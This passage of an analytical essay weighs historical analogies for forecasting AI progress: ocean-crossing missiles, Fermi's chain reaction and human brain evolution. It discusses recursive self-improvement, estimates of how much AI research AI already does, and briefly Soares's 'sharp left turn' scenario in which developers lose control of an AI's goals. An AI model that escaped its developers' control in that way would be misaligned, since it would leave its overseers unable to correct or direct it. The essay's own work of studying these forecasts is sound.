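A ballistic missile therefore could not cross the ocean slowly. As with airplanes before 1919, missile range could grow steadily without affecting the transatlantic speed record until one model could make the crossing. The jump did not have to happen, since airplanes might have become as fast first. But Grace points out that rockets were gaining speed more quickly than airplanes, and anyone who knew this could have expected a jump once rockets could cross the ocean.

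Such a forecast requires knowing which method to watch and having access to the results, but both the V-2 and the R-7 were secret military projects.

### Is there a law against it?

In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), Nicholas Carlini accepts the logic of the comparison but questions whether it applies to language models. Carlini, a computer security researcher who was about to join Anthropic, describes people who try to reach the moon with taller towers, then balloons and finally rockets. He once thought language models were another tower. But physics explains why towers and balloons can't reach the moon, and no similar law is known for language models. Critics have instead named abilities they think the models can't acquire.

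This is the kind of disanalogy that Bartha's conditions are meant to identify. The balloon's ceiling follows from the density of air, which people could measure before anyone had flown very high. Nobody has derived a ceiling for language models from an independent measurement. The comparison therefore shows that a method can have a hidden limit, but it gives no reason to think that language models have one.

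Carlini still expects something fundamental to get in the way of exponential progress, though he says he has no idea what. He asks who has the burden of proof once a trend has held while the inputs grew a millionfold, and leaves the question open. In March 2025 he thought it possible that AGI would arrive within three years, and also possible that progress would plateau for five years.

The plateau Carlini describes could come from a lack of money rather than a physical limit. NASA received 0.1 percent of the US federal budget when it began in 1958. Its funding grew tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four, but then its share of the budget fell by half and never recovered. Nobody has walked on the moon since 1972, although rockets can get there. Language models have also relied on rapidly growing budgets, and a company could lose its investors while it still has ideas to try.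 Carlini saw a possible early sign of this in GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a few weeks before he wrote, because it cost much more to run than GPT-4 and scored only slightly better.

The Epoch Capabilities Index shows no plateau in the next 21 months. Sceptics can fairly reply that progress after GPT-4.5 owed much to the training that produces reasoning models, and less to making models larger. The old method may have stalled more or less as predicted if that training counts as a new method, but the prediction has failed so far if it counts as an improvement to the old one. The evidence favors the second reading, because the networks are of the same general kind and still begin by learning to predict text. Either way, the change took months and did not require the replacement for language models that LeCun and other critics had said AI would need.

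### Limits that critics have named

Carlini urged sceptics to name in advance a specific ability that would change their minds, and suggested four. LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus have also made claims that readers can date and check.

| Source of the claim | Supposed limit | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini's list, 2025 | Learning a new game or programming language from its rules or manual | Largely crossed |
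| Carlini's list, 2025 | Producing better work than the training data contains | Crossed |
| Carlini's list, 2025 | Reasoning more than a fixed number of steps ahead | Crossed |
| Carlini's list, 2025 | Creating new knowledge | Crossed in mathematics |
| LeCun, January 2022 | Learning from text that an object on a table moves with the table | Crossed |
| Marcus, March 2022 | Continuing to gain much from larger scale | Wrong so far |
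| LeCun, March 2023 | Keeping long answers correct without a major redesign | Crossed in practice |
| Marcus, June 2022 | Doing at least three of five set tasks by 2029 | Not yet due |
| LeCun, January 2025 | Remaining the dominant kind of AI for more than three to five years | Not yet due |

Carlini's first limit depends on what counts as learning. OpenAI's o3 had already solved puzzles from the ARC-AGI test after seeing fewer than four examples of each, though at great expense. In 2024 Google reported that its Gemini 1.5 model, given a grammar book, could translate into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, about as well as a person who had studied the same book. So models can learn from a manual they are given, but they still learn slowly in training and on the job.

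For the second limit, Carlini cites models that were trained only on the chess games of weak players but played better than any of those players. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a stronger example, since no training data contained a proof. Neither case shows that copying alone is enough for research. Developers of reasoning models have them attempt hard problems and then reinforce whatever led to correct answers, so the models also learn from their own successes.

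The third limit applies to a single step, because a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, or word fragment, it produces. But it can write out intermediate results and use them in the next step, much as a person uses paper. Carlini compares the remaining limit to a computer's finite memory, which makes the computer less than fully general in theory but rarely matters in practice.

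Only the fourth limit, new knowledge, was a real test when Carlini listed it. He had marked the first three as already partly wrong, so their failure is weak evidence of how well critics can find limits. He called new knowledge perhaps the last barrier he could think of, and warned that it was hard to define because most new work applies old ideas to different problems. The mathematical results of 2026 crossed it by any ordinary definition. But mathematics has an advantage because computers can check proofs, and a critic could still defend a narrower limit for fields without such checks.

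LeCun said on a podcast that no text explains what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within about a year, OpenAI's models were answering such questions correctly.

LeCun's 2023 argument was closer to the kind of law Carlini wanted. He argued that a long answer will almost certainly fail if each token has even a small chance of taking it irrecoverably off course, just as one mistake ruins the 50-step task. Yet reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, and this makes them more accurate. His conclusion doesn't apply to models that have learned to notice errors and try again. Training models to do this could count as the redesign LeCun asked for, though he had a different kind of system in mind.

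In an essay of March 2022, Marcus wrote that deep learning was hitting a wall and might already be near the point of diminishing returns. GPT-4 came out a year later. Some of the faults he stressed, such as invented facts, are still common. Three months after the essay, he offered Elon Musk a bet on whether AI could do five tasks by 2029, including understanding a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and converting written mathematical proofs into a form that computers can check. AI has become much better at converting proofs, but no robot is known to cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen.

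On this record, people who named a specific intellectual task that language models could never do have usually been proved wrong within a few years. Carlini includes himself, because around 2021 he was fairly certain that predicting the next word would never produce more than a few coherent paragraphs. The sample is biased, since failed predictions attract more attention than limits that hold, and it doesn't test the broadest claims. Still, it shows that critics' intuitions have been much worse at predicting the limits of these models than the density of air was at predicting the limits of balloons.

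### If AI needs a new method

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, the writer Scott Alexander disputed the common inference that powerful AI must be far off if the sceptics are right that language models will stall. Even LeCun expects the first AGI to come from some form of deep learning, so the missing invention may be no bigger than the ones that produced language models.

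Alexander estimates the wait with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted *T* years will typically last about *T* more. In one common form,

chance that the wait exceeds *t* more years = *T* ÷ (*T* + *t*)

The design behind today's language models dates from 2017, nine years before he wrote. The rule gives an even chance of an equally important invention within nine years and a 25 percent chance within three, because the chance of going three more years without one is 9 ÷ 12, or 75 percent. For an invention as important as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25 percent after about five years. So even someone who accepts the sceptics' premise should take seriously the possibility of a new method by about 2030.

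The rule is crude because it uses only the age of the current method. In 1803, twenty years after the first crewed balloon flights, it would have given an even chance of a better way to reach great heights by 1823. Guns didn't break the balloons' height record until 1914, and the rule gives a wait that long about a 15 percent chance. Alexander thinks AI should advance faster than the rule suggests because the number of researchers has grown quickly and AI will increasingly help them.

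His second argument is that a stall would be short. Companies have little reason to risk money on a new method while the old one still turns computation into better results. If the old method stops doing so, they will spend a few months trying existing proposals, and then progress will resume from the same level at the same rate. The five years between the invention of the transformer (the network design behind language models) and ChatGPT went mostly into building larger systems. The computers are now in place, so a new method could use them immediately. Alexander concludes that extrapolating from language models is the best way to forecast AI, even if a different method produces the later advances.

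Computing developed in much the same way. Carlini notes that nobody could have packed a million vacuum tubes into a square inch, but transistors removed that limit and computers kept improving.

The crewed altitude record supports half of Alexander's claim. Balloons and propeller aircraft doubled the record from 11 kilometers in 1923 to 22 in 1935. Rocket-powered aircraft started almost exactly where balloons had stopped, at 24 kilometers in 1951, and improved at a similar pace, reaching 51 by early 1961. However, the gap between the two lasted sixteen years, not a few months, probably because the Second World War drew engineers to other work. Gagarin then broke the trend, going more than six times as high just two weeks after the last rocket aircraft record before his flight.

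### A different kind of learner

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, shares LeCun's view that language models will never reach superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. Unlike Alexander, he thinks the successor to language models will need so little computation and engineering that today's trends can't be used to predict it.

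Byrnes's evidence is the human brain. The same basic design, unmodified, lets people learn farming, physics or the controls of an unfamiliar robot. He infers that the brain uses a fairly simple learning method that nobody has yet worked out. In his view, companies make up for not having it with enormous amounts of data, computation and engineering. He guesses that the method could train a human-level AI on something like one gaming graphics chip.

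The suddenness comes from a difference in how the two kinds of AI learn. Language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, which makes them useful early but, Byrnes argues, naturally limits them to existing human knowledge. A learner that works things out for itself would look unimpressive until it could do intellectual work that language models can't, and by then its designers would have solved nearly all the hard problems. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Reaching the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but going far beyond that level took little more.

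Byrnes estimates that perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research would separate the point when such an AI first seems relevant from the point when it is superintelligent. This would take at most about two calendar years, and possibly less than a week if one training run passes both points. The AI would not need to improve itself for this to happen. Byrnes gives "probably 5–25 years" for the arrival of AGI and stresses that he is guessing.

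Byrnes considers the obvious objection that someone would already have found such a profitable method. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but cites a few inventions that could have come much earlier, such as wheels on suitcases. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved despite a million-dollar prize, and doubts that billions of dollars would necessarily have produced a proof. A year and a half later, a company that had spent billions on AI produced one. This weakens the example, though it doesn't show that spending can produce every missing idea.

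The proof is stronger evidence against the claimed ceiling. Language models have gone beyond existing human knowledge in mathematics, where Byrnes expected them to remain research tools rather than become independent researchers. He could reply that mathematics is unusually easy to check, and that no AI has passed his main test, which is to found a company and build it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help.

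Byrnes also argues that progress will be gradual only if some bottleneck slows the new AI down after it becomes impressive but before it becomes superintelligent, and he can't think of one. But Langley didn't expect control to be his problem, and failing to think of an obstacle is weak evidence that none exists, especially for a machine nobody has designed.

Among the altitude and speed records, the ocean-crossing missile most closely matches what Byrnes describes. A missile slow enough to fit the old trend could not have crossed the ocean, and Byrnes thinks a brain-like learner too weak to surpass people could not compete with language models. But rocket engineers knew how wide the Atlantic was and could measure each new missile's range. Researchers working on new kinds of learners can compare how much data and computation each needs on small problems, but they don't know what result would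 mean that the next version will be able to compete with language models.

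## The nuclear chain reaction

Writers who expect AI to suddenly start improving itself often compare it to the first nuclear reactor. The reactor's builders could measure how close they were to a chain reaction before they had one, much as the engineers who built the first intercontinental missile could calculate how fast it had to fly.

### How a pile crosses the line

When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases energy and two or three new neutrons. Some of these escape, and others disappear into atoms that do not split. Physicists use *k* for the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. Each generation is *k* times as large as the one before, so

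fissions in generation *n* = fissions at the start × *k*ⁿ

Suppose a pile of uranium starts with 1,000 fissions.

| *k* | After 100 generations | After 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 366 | None |
| 1.00 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1.01 | 2,705 | About 21 million |

A 2 percent difference in *k* separates a reaction that dies out from one that grows 21,000-fold without outside help.

Measurements taken below the threshold can show where it lies. A few uranium atoms are always splitting spontaneously, and the pile multiplies the neutrons they release by 1 ÷ (1 − *k*), which is 10 when *k* is 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. As the pile grows, the neutron count rises ever more steeply, but its inverse falls steadily and reaches zero at the threshold. Enrico Fermi's team used this method in November 1942 as they stacked graphite and uranium under the stands of a Chicago football field.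 They measured the neutrons as the pile grew, predicted that it would be large enough at about the 57th layer, and stopped there.

On December 2 they pulled out the last control rod, which absorbed neutrons, a little at a time. At each step the count rose and leveled off, until in mid-afternoon it kept rising. *k* had reached about 1.0006. At that value the count doubles in

ln 2 ÷ 0.0006 = 1,155 generations

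which took about two minutes. Fermi let the power reach roughly half a watt and had the rods put back.

The reaction was this slow only because fission releases a few neutrons late. More than 99 percent appear at once, and in a graphite pile they cause the next fission within about a thousandth of a second. The rest appear seconds later, which raises the average time between generations to about a tenth of a second. As long as *k* stays below roughly 1.007, the reaction needs these late neutrons to grow. Further above that value, the number of neutrons can double in a fraction of a second, too fast for anyone to move a control rod.

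The imagined scientist in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* knows that a threshold exists but not where it is. Fermi's team was in that position in 1939, but in 1942 they knew where the threshold was.

### Rutherford, Szilard and the bomb

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He was right about the method he knew, which was to split atoms by firing particles at them. Nearly all the particles missed, so the beam used far more energy than the few hits released.

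Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, read about the speech in a newspaper and that autumn thought of a way around the problem. If an atom struck by one neutron released two, the reaction would supply its own particles. He applied for a patent in 1934, but he did not know which element would work. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the uranium atoms had split. The physicist Isidor Rabi recalled that even then Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 percent.

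Szilard made his forecast nine years before the first reactor, based on a mechanism and the condition it needed to work rather than on a trend. He gave no date, because the date depended on a discovery that nobody had made. Rutherford made the mistake of judging whether a goal was achievable by the limits of the methods he knew, as many critics of language models did.

The bomb came less than three years after the reactor. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* measures explosives by the weight of TNT needed to match one unit of their weight. Chemical explosives had gone from about 0.5 to 2 on this scale in roughly a thousand years, or one doubling every 500 years. The Nagasaki bomb scored about 4,500, another 11 doublings, which would have taken more than 5,000 years at the old rate. AI Impacts' fuller data give about 7,000 years, and the estimate is still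 over 3,000 years if one assumes a straight-line trend or leaves out early gunpowder.

Cost shows no such jump:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | 5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | 10,500 |
| Nuclear bombs to 1946, cost of making one more | 16,800 |
| Nuclear bombs to 1946, including development | 111,000 |
| American nuclear weapons planned in 2013 | 400 |

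These figures are rough. The prices for ammonium nitrate and TNT cover only the material, so finished conventional bombs cost more, and some of the weapons planned in 2013 may have been refurbished old ones. There is also no long record of prices from which to compute a discontinuity. But explosive power per dollar probably made no great leap in 1945, and the large savings seem to have come later.

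Grace lists four features of nuclear weapons that might explain the jump in power for their weight:

- They used a newly discovered physical process. Splitting a uranium atom releases tens of millions of times as much energy as a typical chemical reaction between atoms.
- The United States spent about $23 billion on them in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before.
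- Scientists understood that such weapons were possible only after they were already worth building.
- They needed a critical mass, so a very small version would not have worked.

The gap between nuclear and chemical energy is the main reason the jump was so large. AI Impacts notes that the 7,000-year jump does not seem to come directly from the chain reaction. A chain reaction among chemical explosives would still release only chemical energy.

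There were no intermediate steps partly because people understood so late that a bomb was possible. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* argues that if people had known for decades that a bomb could be built at a huge price, a government could have saved up and built one as soon as it was worth the money. Instead, the Americans started almost as soon as they realized it was feasible. According to AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, even physicists had generally thought such weapons impossible a few years before, so nobody had considered and rejected the investment.

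AI shares only some of this. Companies are spending enormous sums, but they increased their spending gradually over years and sold products along the way. AI research has not uncovered a new source of energy, and people have discussed self-improving machines for more than sixty years, so the idea did not arrive late. The comparison therefore depends almost entirely on the threshold, which was not the main reason for the famous jump.

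### Self-improvement as a critical mass

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing compared minds to nuclear piles. He suggested that an idea put into most human minds produces, on average, less than one idea in return, like a neutron entering a pile too small to sustain a chain reaction. He thought a few minds were above the critical size, and he asked whether a machine could be too.

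The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave the argument its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

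The argument has a gap, because each machine might improve on the last by less and less. A series of gains such as 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … can go on forever without the total passing 2. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) therefore concentrates on what he calls returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much thinking ability an AI gains by using the ability it already has to improve itself. If each gain leads to a larger one, progress keeps accelerating.

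Forethought, a research organization in Oxford, turned this into a quantity one can try to estimate. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson suppose that AI has taken over all AI research while the number of computer chips stays fixed. Better software then works like a larger research staff, because the same chips can do more thinking. They define *r* as the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort to date doubles. After each doubling of software, research goes twice as fast, but the next doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much of it. So

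time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last = 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2

If *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time. If *r* is above 1, each doubling is faster than the last, and if it is below 1, each is slower. The table assumes that the first doubling takes three months.

| *r* | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 43 months | 160 months |
| 1.0 | 3 months | 30 months |
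| 1.2 | 1 month | 19 months |
| 2.0 | 4 days | 10 months |

In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden give a middle estimate of 1.2 for *r*, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Allowing for limits on how efficient software can become, they estimate about a 60 percent chance of more than three years of ordinary progress in a single year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten.

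The number 1 has the same mathematical role for *r* as for *k*, but it matters much less in practice. A reactor goes through thousands of generations in minutes, so a *k* even slightly above 1 soon produces an enormous reaction. Software may have only a few dozen doublings left before it reaches its limits. In the table, raising *r* from 1.0 to 1.2 shortens ten doublings from 30 months to 19, which is important but far smaller than the difference between a cold pile and an explosion. If *r* is below 1, research still continues, though more slowly, and companies can add chips.

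*r* also matters fully only when AI no longer needs human researchers. Until then, increasing the share of research that AI can do is the closest equivalent to adding another layer to the pile.

### Three objections

Ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. *r* already includes this effect, so diminishing returns are a reason to doubt that *r* is above 1, not a separate obstacle. Estimates of *r* are weak because they come from years when companies were hiring researchers and buying chips at the same time, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. *r* should also fall as software nears its limits.

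Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. A common formula in economics shows how much this could matter. If labor and computing for experiments are equally important, and both start at 1,

research output = (½ × labor^ρ + ½ × computing^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ describes how well one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative and computing stays at 1, even unlimited labor raises output only to 2^(−1/ρ). Output can at most double if ρ is −1, but it can grow 32-fold if ρ is −0.2. With the lower maximum, there could be a burst of progress but no explosion. Davidson replies that a very large staff of AI researchers could adapt by running smaller experiments, stopping bad ones early and choosing better ones. Nobody has had such a staff, so how much this would help is uncertain.

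Finally, developers take months to train a large new model, so an improvement cannot immediately help find the next one. In another Forethought analysis, Davidson concludes that retraining would slow an explosion but probably not prevent it, because better software also shortens training. Late neutrons have a similar effect in a reactor. They gave Fermi minutes to react instead of a second or so, although they don't determine whether the reaction grows. The delay in AI is less dependable, because developers can improve a finished model with better tools or a little extra training.

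### How much AI research AI does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimated that its model Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work but did none of it entirely on its own.

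IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records. Claude then investigated how much AI had contributed to each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the grades. Relying on Claude for both steps is an obvious weakness. The rise since February is large enough that it is probably real, but the exact percentage deserves little trust.

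Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure how much faster research went. If the 26 percent that Claude led had taken no time, and everything else had taken as long as before, research would have gone only 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. The slowest remaining steps soon limit the overall speed. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

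OpenAI's figures are similar. Its AI agents do more than three days of work for every day a human researcher works, according to *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026). But people still choose the priorities and judge the results, and *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) warns that overall progress will probably lag behind such measures.

Developers' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work can be quite unreliable, according to METR (2026). In an experiment METR reported in February 2026, the measured effect of AI on newly recruited developers' speed was about 4 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. METR thought the true gain could be much higher, because the developers and tasks that stood to benefit most were often missing from the experiment.

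A more direct test measures how well models choose experiments, which matters if chips are the bottleneck. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model, so programming skill did not affect the comparison. The standard was the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37), meaning that it needed less than half the computing to reach the same score. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt.

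The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the final scores are still doubling every 14.6 months. One possible reason is that scores level off late in an experiment, so a slightly better researcher reaches the same score with much less computing. Both results may be correct, and whether the study shows an acceleration depends on which measure is used. The problems were also small, using at most 40 hours on one high-end chip, so the study can't show how well a model would plan a company's most expensive experiments.

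### Whether AI has sped up AI progress

The best evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on 11 weeks of work with internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

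The main public number comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8, which covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. Anthropic had also gone through a slow period before late 2025, which could exaggerate the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

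METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause. It thought that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the increase. On the central figures, AI alone would then account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, a speedup of 1.7 times. The 80 percent is a subjective judgment, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. Before the report was published, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

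A trend can speed up because of a new training method, without any runaway loop, so the cause of an acceleration needs separate evidence. Epoch AI found that progress on its index had already sped up in 2024, when AI did far less of the research, and that speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models.

Doubling the pace of progress would require AI to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why in terms of effective compute, the computation used to train a model multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms. Researchers improve only the algorithms. If these supply half to two thirds of normal growth, they must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.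 If research output depends equally on labor and on computing for experiments,

research output = √(labor × computing)

then researchers with the same chips must work 4 to 9 times as fast. Cotra raises this to about 10 because faster research has also used up the easy ideas sooner.

In an informal poll, Anthropic's staff said its best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. The agreement is striking, but it is weak evidence because METR's developer study gives reason to distrust such answers. Other estimates of the speedup researchers would need vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses about 5 times. Anthropic's earlier estimate was far higher, at roughly ten times the effect it was then observing.

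Several well-informed observers had expected a smaller speedup. Before METR's report, Todd thought, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that AI was probably helping researchers too little to speed up progress much. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If METR's central estimate is right, the feedback that Good described is already operating and is stronger than these forecasters thought.

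That is still not evidence of a threshold, because a pile well below critical mass also amplifies its small supply of neutrons, doubling it when *k* is only 0.5. Fermi could plot the inverse of the neutron count and see how many more layers the pile needed to reach criticality. AI developers can't make such a plot because nobody knows how the pace of research should change as AI's share of it rises. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace as a warning line, but the company chose that number, and it doesn't mark a mathematical threshold.

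METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Cotra notes that a simple extrapolation of compounding gains leads to superintelligence within that time. That extrapolation requires the gains to keep growing, but under the diminishing returns Cotra describes, AI must help researchers more and more just to keep progress at twice its old pace. The reaction in a reactor with *k* above 1 keeps growing if its builders leave it alone, whereas Anthropic's pace would drift back toward its old level if its models stopped becoming more useful to its researchers.

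## The evolution of human intelligence

Humans became far more capable than any other animal without being able to redesign their own brains. People who expect AI to advance suddenly therefore treat human evolution as evidence that a jump could happen even if AI never learns to improve itself. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's but has much the same structure, and the two lineages separated only six or seven million years ago. Yet only humans have built cities and flown to the moon. On this view, if such a modest change to the brain made so much difference, a modest change to an AI might do the same.

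### From apes to AI

Yudkowsky used this argument in a debate with Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. The two debated again in person in June 2011, according to Dai and Crowley in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014. ("Foom" is slang for an AI becoming superintelligent very quickly.)

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, a post from the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky explains how steady evolution could have sudden results. He guesses that our ancestors' ability to understand other minds helped them understand their own, that this supported language, and that language made politics possible, which rewarded quick wits. Natural selection could do this without speeding up, once it reached a point where each improvement made another easy to find. Chimpanzees never reached that point. Yudkowsky admits that fossils don't show the order of events, and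 that human evolution is a single example of a process very different from human thought.

Nate Soares, who worked with Yudkowsky, gave the idea its best-known name, the "sharp left turn". In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicts that some AI will start to work well in fields far from its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He points out that humans reached the moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering. He worries mainly that developers would lose control of the AI's goals at the same moment, but that worry depends on the claim about ability.

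His evidence is that humans sharply changed the trend in several records for the animal kingdom, including airspeed, altitude and the weight of cargo carried. He lists the usual replies, such as that natural selection is a poor designer or that culture made the difference, but chooses not to argue with them. He also concedes that most of the early evidence he expects has already appeared, so people who doubt him now will probably go on doubting until it is too late. Such a forecast is as hard to test in advance as a forecast of a chain reaction at an unknown threshold.

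### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson compared AI to farming and industry instead. Scott Alexander writes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Hanson expected many people to invent many technologies over decades or longer, each building on the last.

Hanson supported this with a numerical model. In a 2000 paper, he modeled the history of the world economy as a few long periods of exponential growth, each much faster than the one before.

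| Period | Time for world output to double | Speedup over the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | 61 times |

The figure for industry comes from Hanson's 2008 article, whereas the best fit in the original paper was 6.3 years. A third speedup of similar size would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months.

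So Hanson did not expect AI's effects to be slow. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether one machine could race ahead of everyone else. A 2006 reply to a draft by Yudkowsky, in *Two draft papers*, had already argued that people copy and trade knowledge, so a small group discovers little compared with what it learns from others. It argued that an AI's discoveries should spread in the same way, unless the AI finds a much better way to produce knowledge and can share the results internally far more easily than with outsiders.

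In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky argued that placing brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI in a single category nearly assumes the conclusion. Hanson answered that his categories came from the economics of growth, which thousands of researchers had tested over decades. Yudkowsky also disagreed with Hanson about why farming mattered. He argued that before writing existed, a hundred times as many people probably did not produce a hundred times as much useful thought. In his view, farming mattered because settled life led to regular trade, then to records of debts, and then to writing, and because surplus food allowed some people to spend their lives on one subject.

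Hanson's model is based on only two speedups, and its figure for hunters depends on guesses about ancient populations. The economist Michael Kremer showed in 1993 that the growth rate of the world's population had risen roughly in step with population itself for most of history, so growth may have accelerated smoothly rather than in separate periods. World output still grows by about 3 percent a year, which doubles it in 23 years. A third speedup has not begun, but the model gives no firm date for one.

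### How the human brain grew

Fossil skulls preserve the size of a brain, though little about its wiring.

| Species | When it lived | Typical brain volume, in cubic centimeters | Typical tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | Today | 390 | Sticks and unshaped stones |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3 to 4 million years ago | 450 | Possibly the first flaked stones |
| *Homo habilis* | About 2 million years ago | 600 | Sharp stone flakes |
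| *Homo erectus* | From 1.9 million years ago | 950 | Hand axes |
| Neanderthal | From 400,000 years ago | 1,450 | Stone points fixed to spears |
| *Homo sapiens* | From 300,000 years ago | 1,350 | Everything from spears to spacecraft |

Brains tripled in size between *Australopithecus*, about 3.2 million years ago, and the first *Homo sapiens*, so

doubling time = 2.9 million years × ln 2 ÷ ln 3 = 1.8 million years

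With a new generation every 25 years, the average brain grew by about 0.001 percent per generation.

This average could conceal jumps if each new species started with a larger brain than the last and its brain size then stopped changing. Thomas Püschel and colleagues tested this in a 2024 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, using fossils that span about seven million years. They separated growth within species from differences between species, and allowed for body size. Growth within species accounted for the whole increase in relative brain size. The remaining differences between species followed body size rather than date. Relative brain size also grew faster within more recent species, but it did not jump at the origin of our own species. The main weakness of this evidence is that only a handful of skulls have been found from some ancient species.

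The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found nothing exceptional in the number of neurons either. She dissolves a brain into an even soup and counts the cell nuclei in samples of it. In 2009 she and her colleagues reported an average of 86 billion neurons in human brains, about as many as expected for a primate brain of that size. The same scaling rule gives about 28 billion for a chimpanzee. Other animals follow different rules. An elephant has about 257 billion neurons, but fewer than 6 billion are in the cerebral cortex, where humans have 16 billion.

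Her result supports Yudkowsky's claim that humans did not need a new kind of brain. Byrnes makes the related point in *Foom & Doom 1* that the brain's design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome. However, tripling the number of neurons is a large increase in resources, and an AI developer who tripled the size of a model would expect a better one. The genetic change may have been much smaller than the physical one, since a few genes found only in humans, such as NOTCH2NL, increase the number of cells that go on to form the cortex.

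Yudkowsky also used the fossil record to estimate the benefit of a larger brain. According to *New report*, a summary of his *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he reasoned that if each addition to intelligence had brought less benefit than the last, one would expect brain growth to have slowed, but it accelerated. However, he noted that selection for intelligence was probably growing stronger, perhaps because rivals were also becoming cleverer, and this could have accelerated brain growth even with diminishing returns.

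### What culture added

People had brains of modern size for almost 300,000 years, about 96 percent of our species' history, before anyone farmed. Larger brains may have been necessary for civilization, but something else must explain why it appeared when it did.

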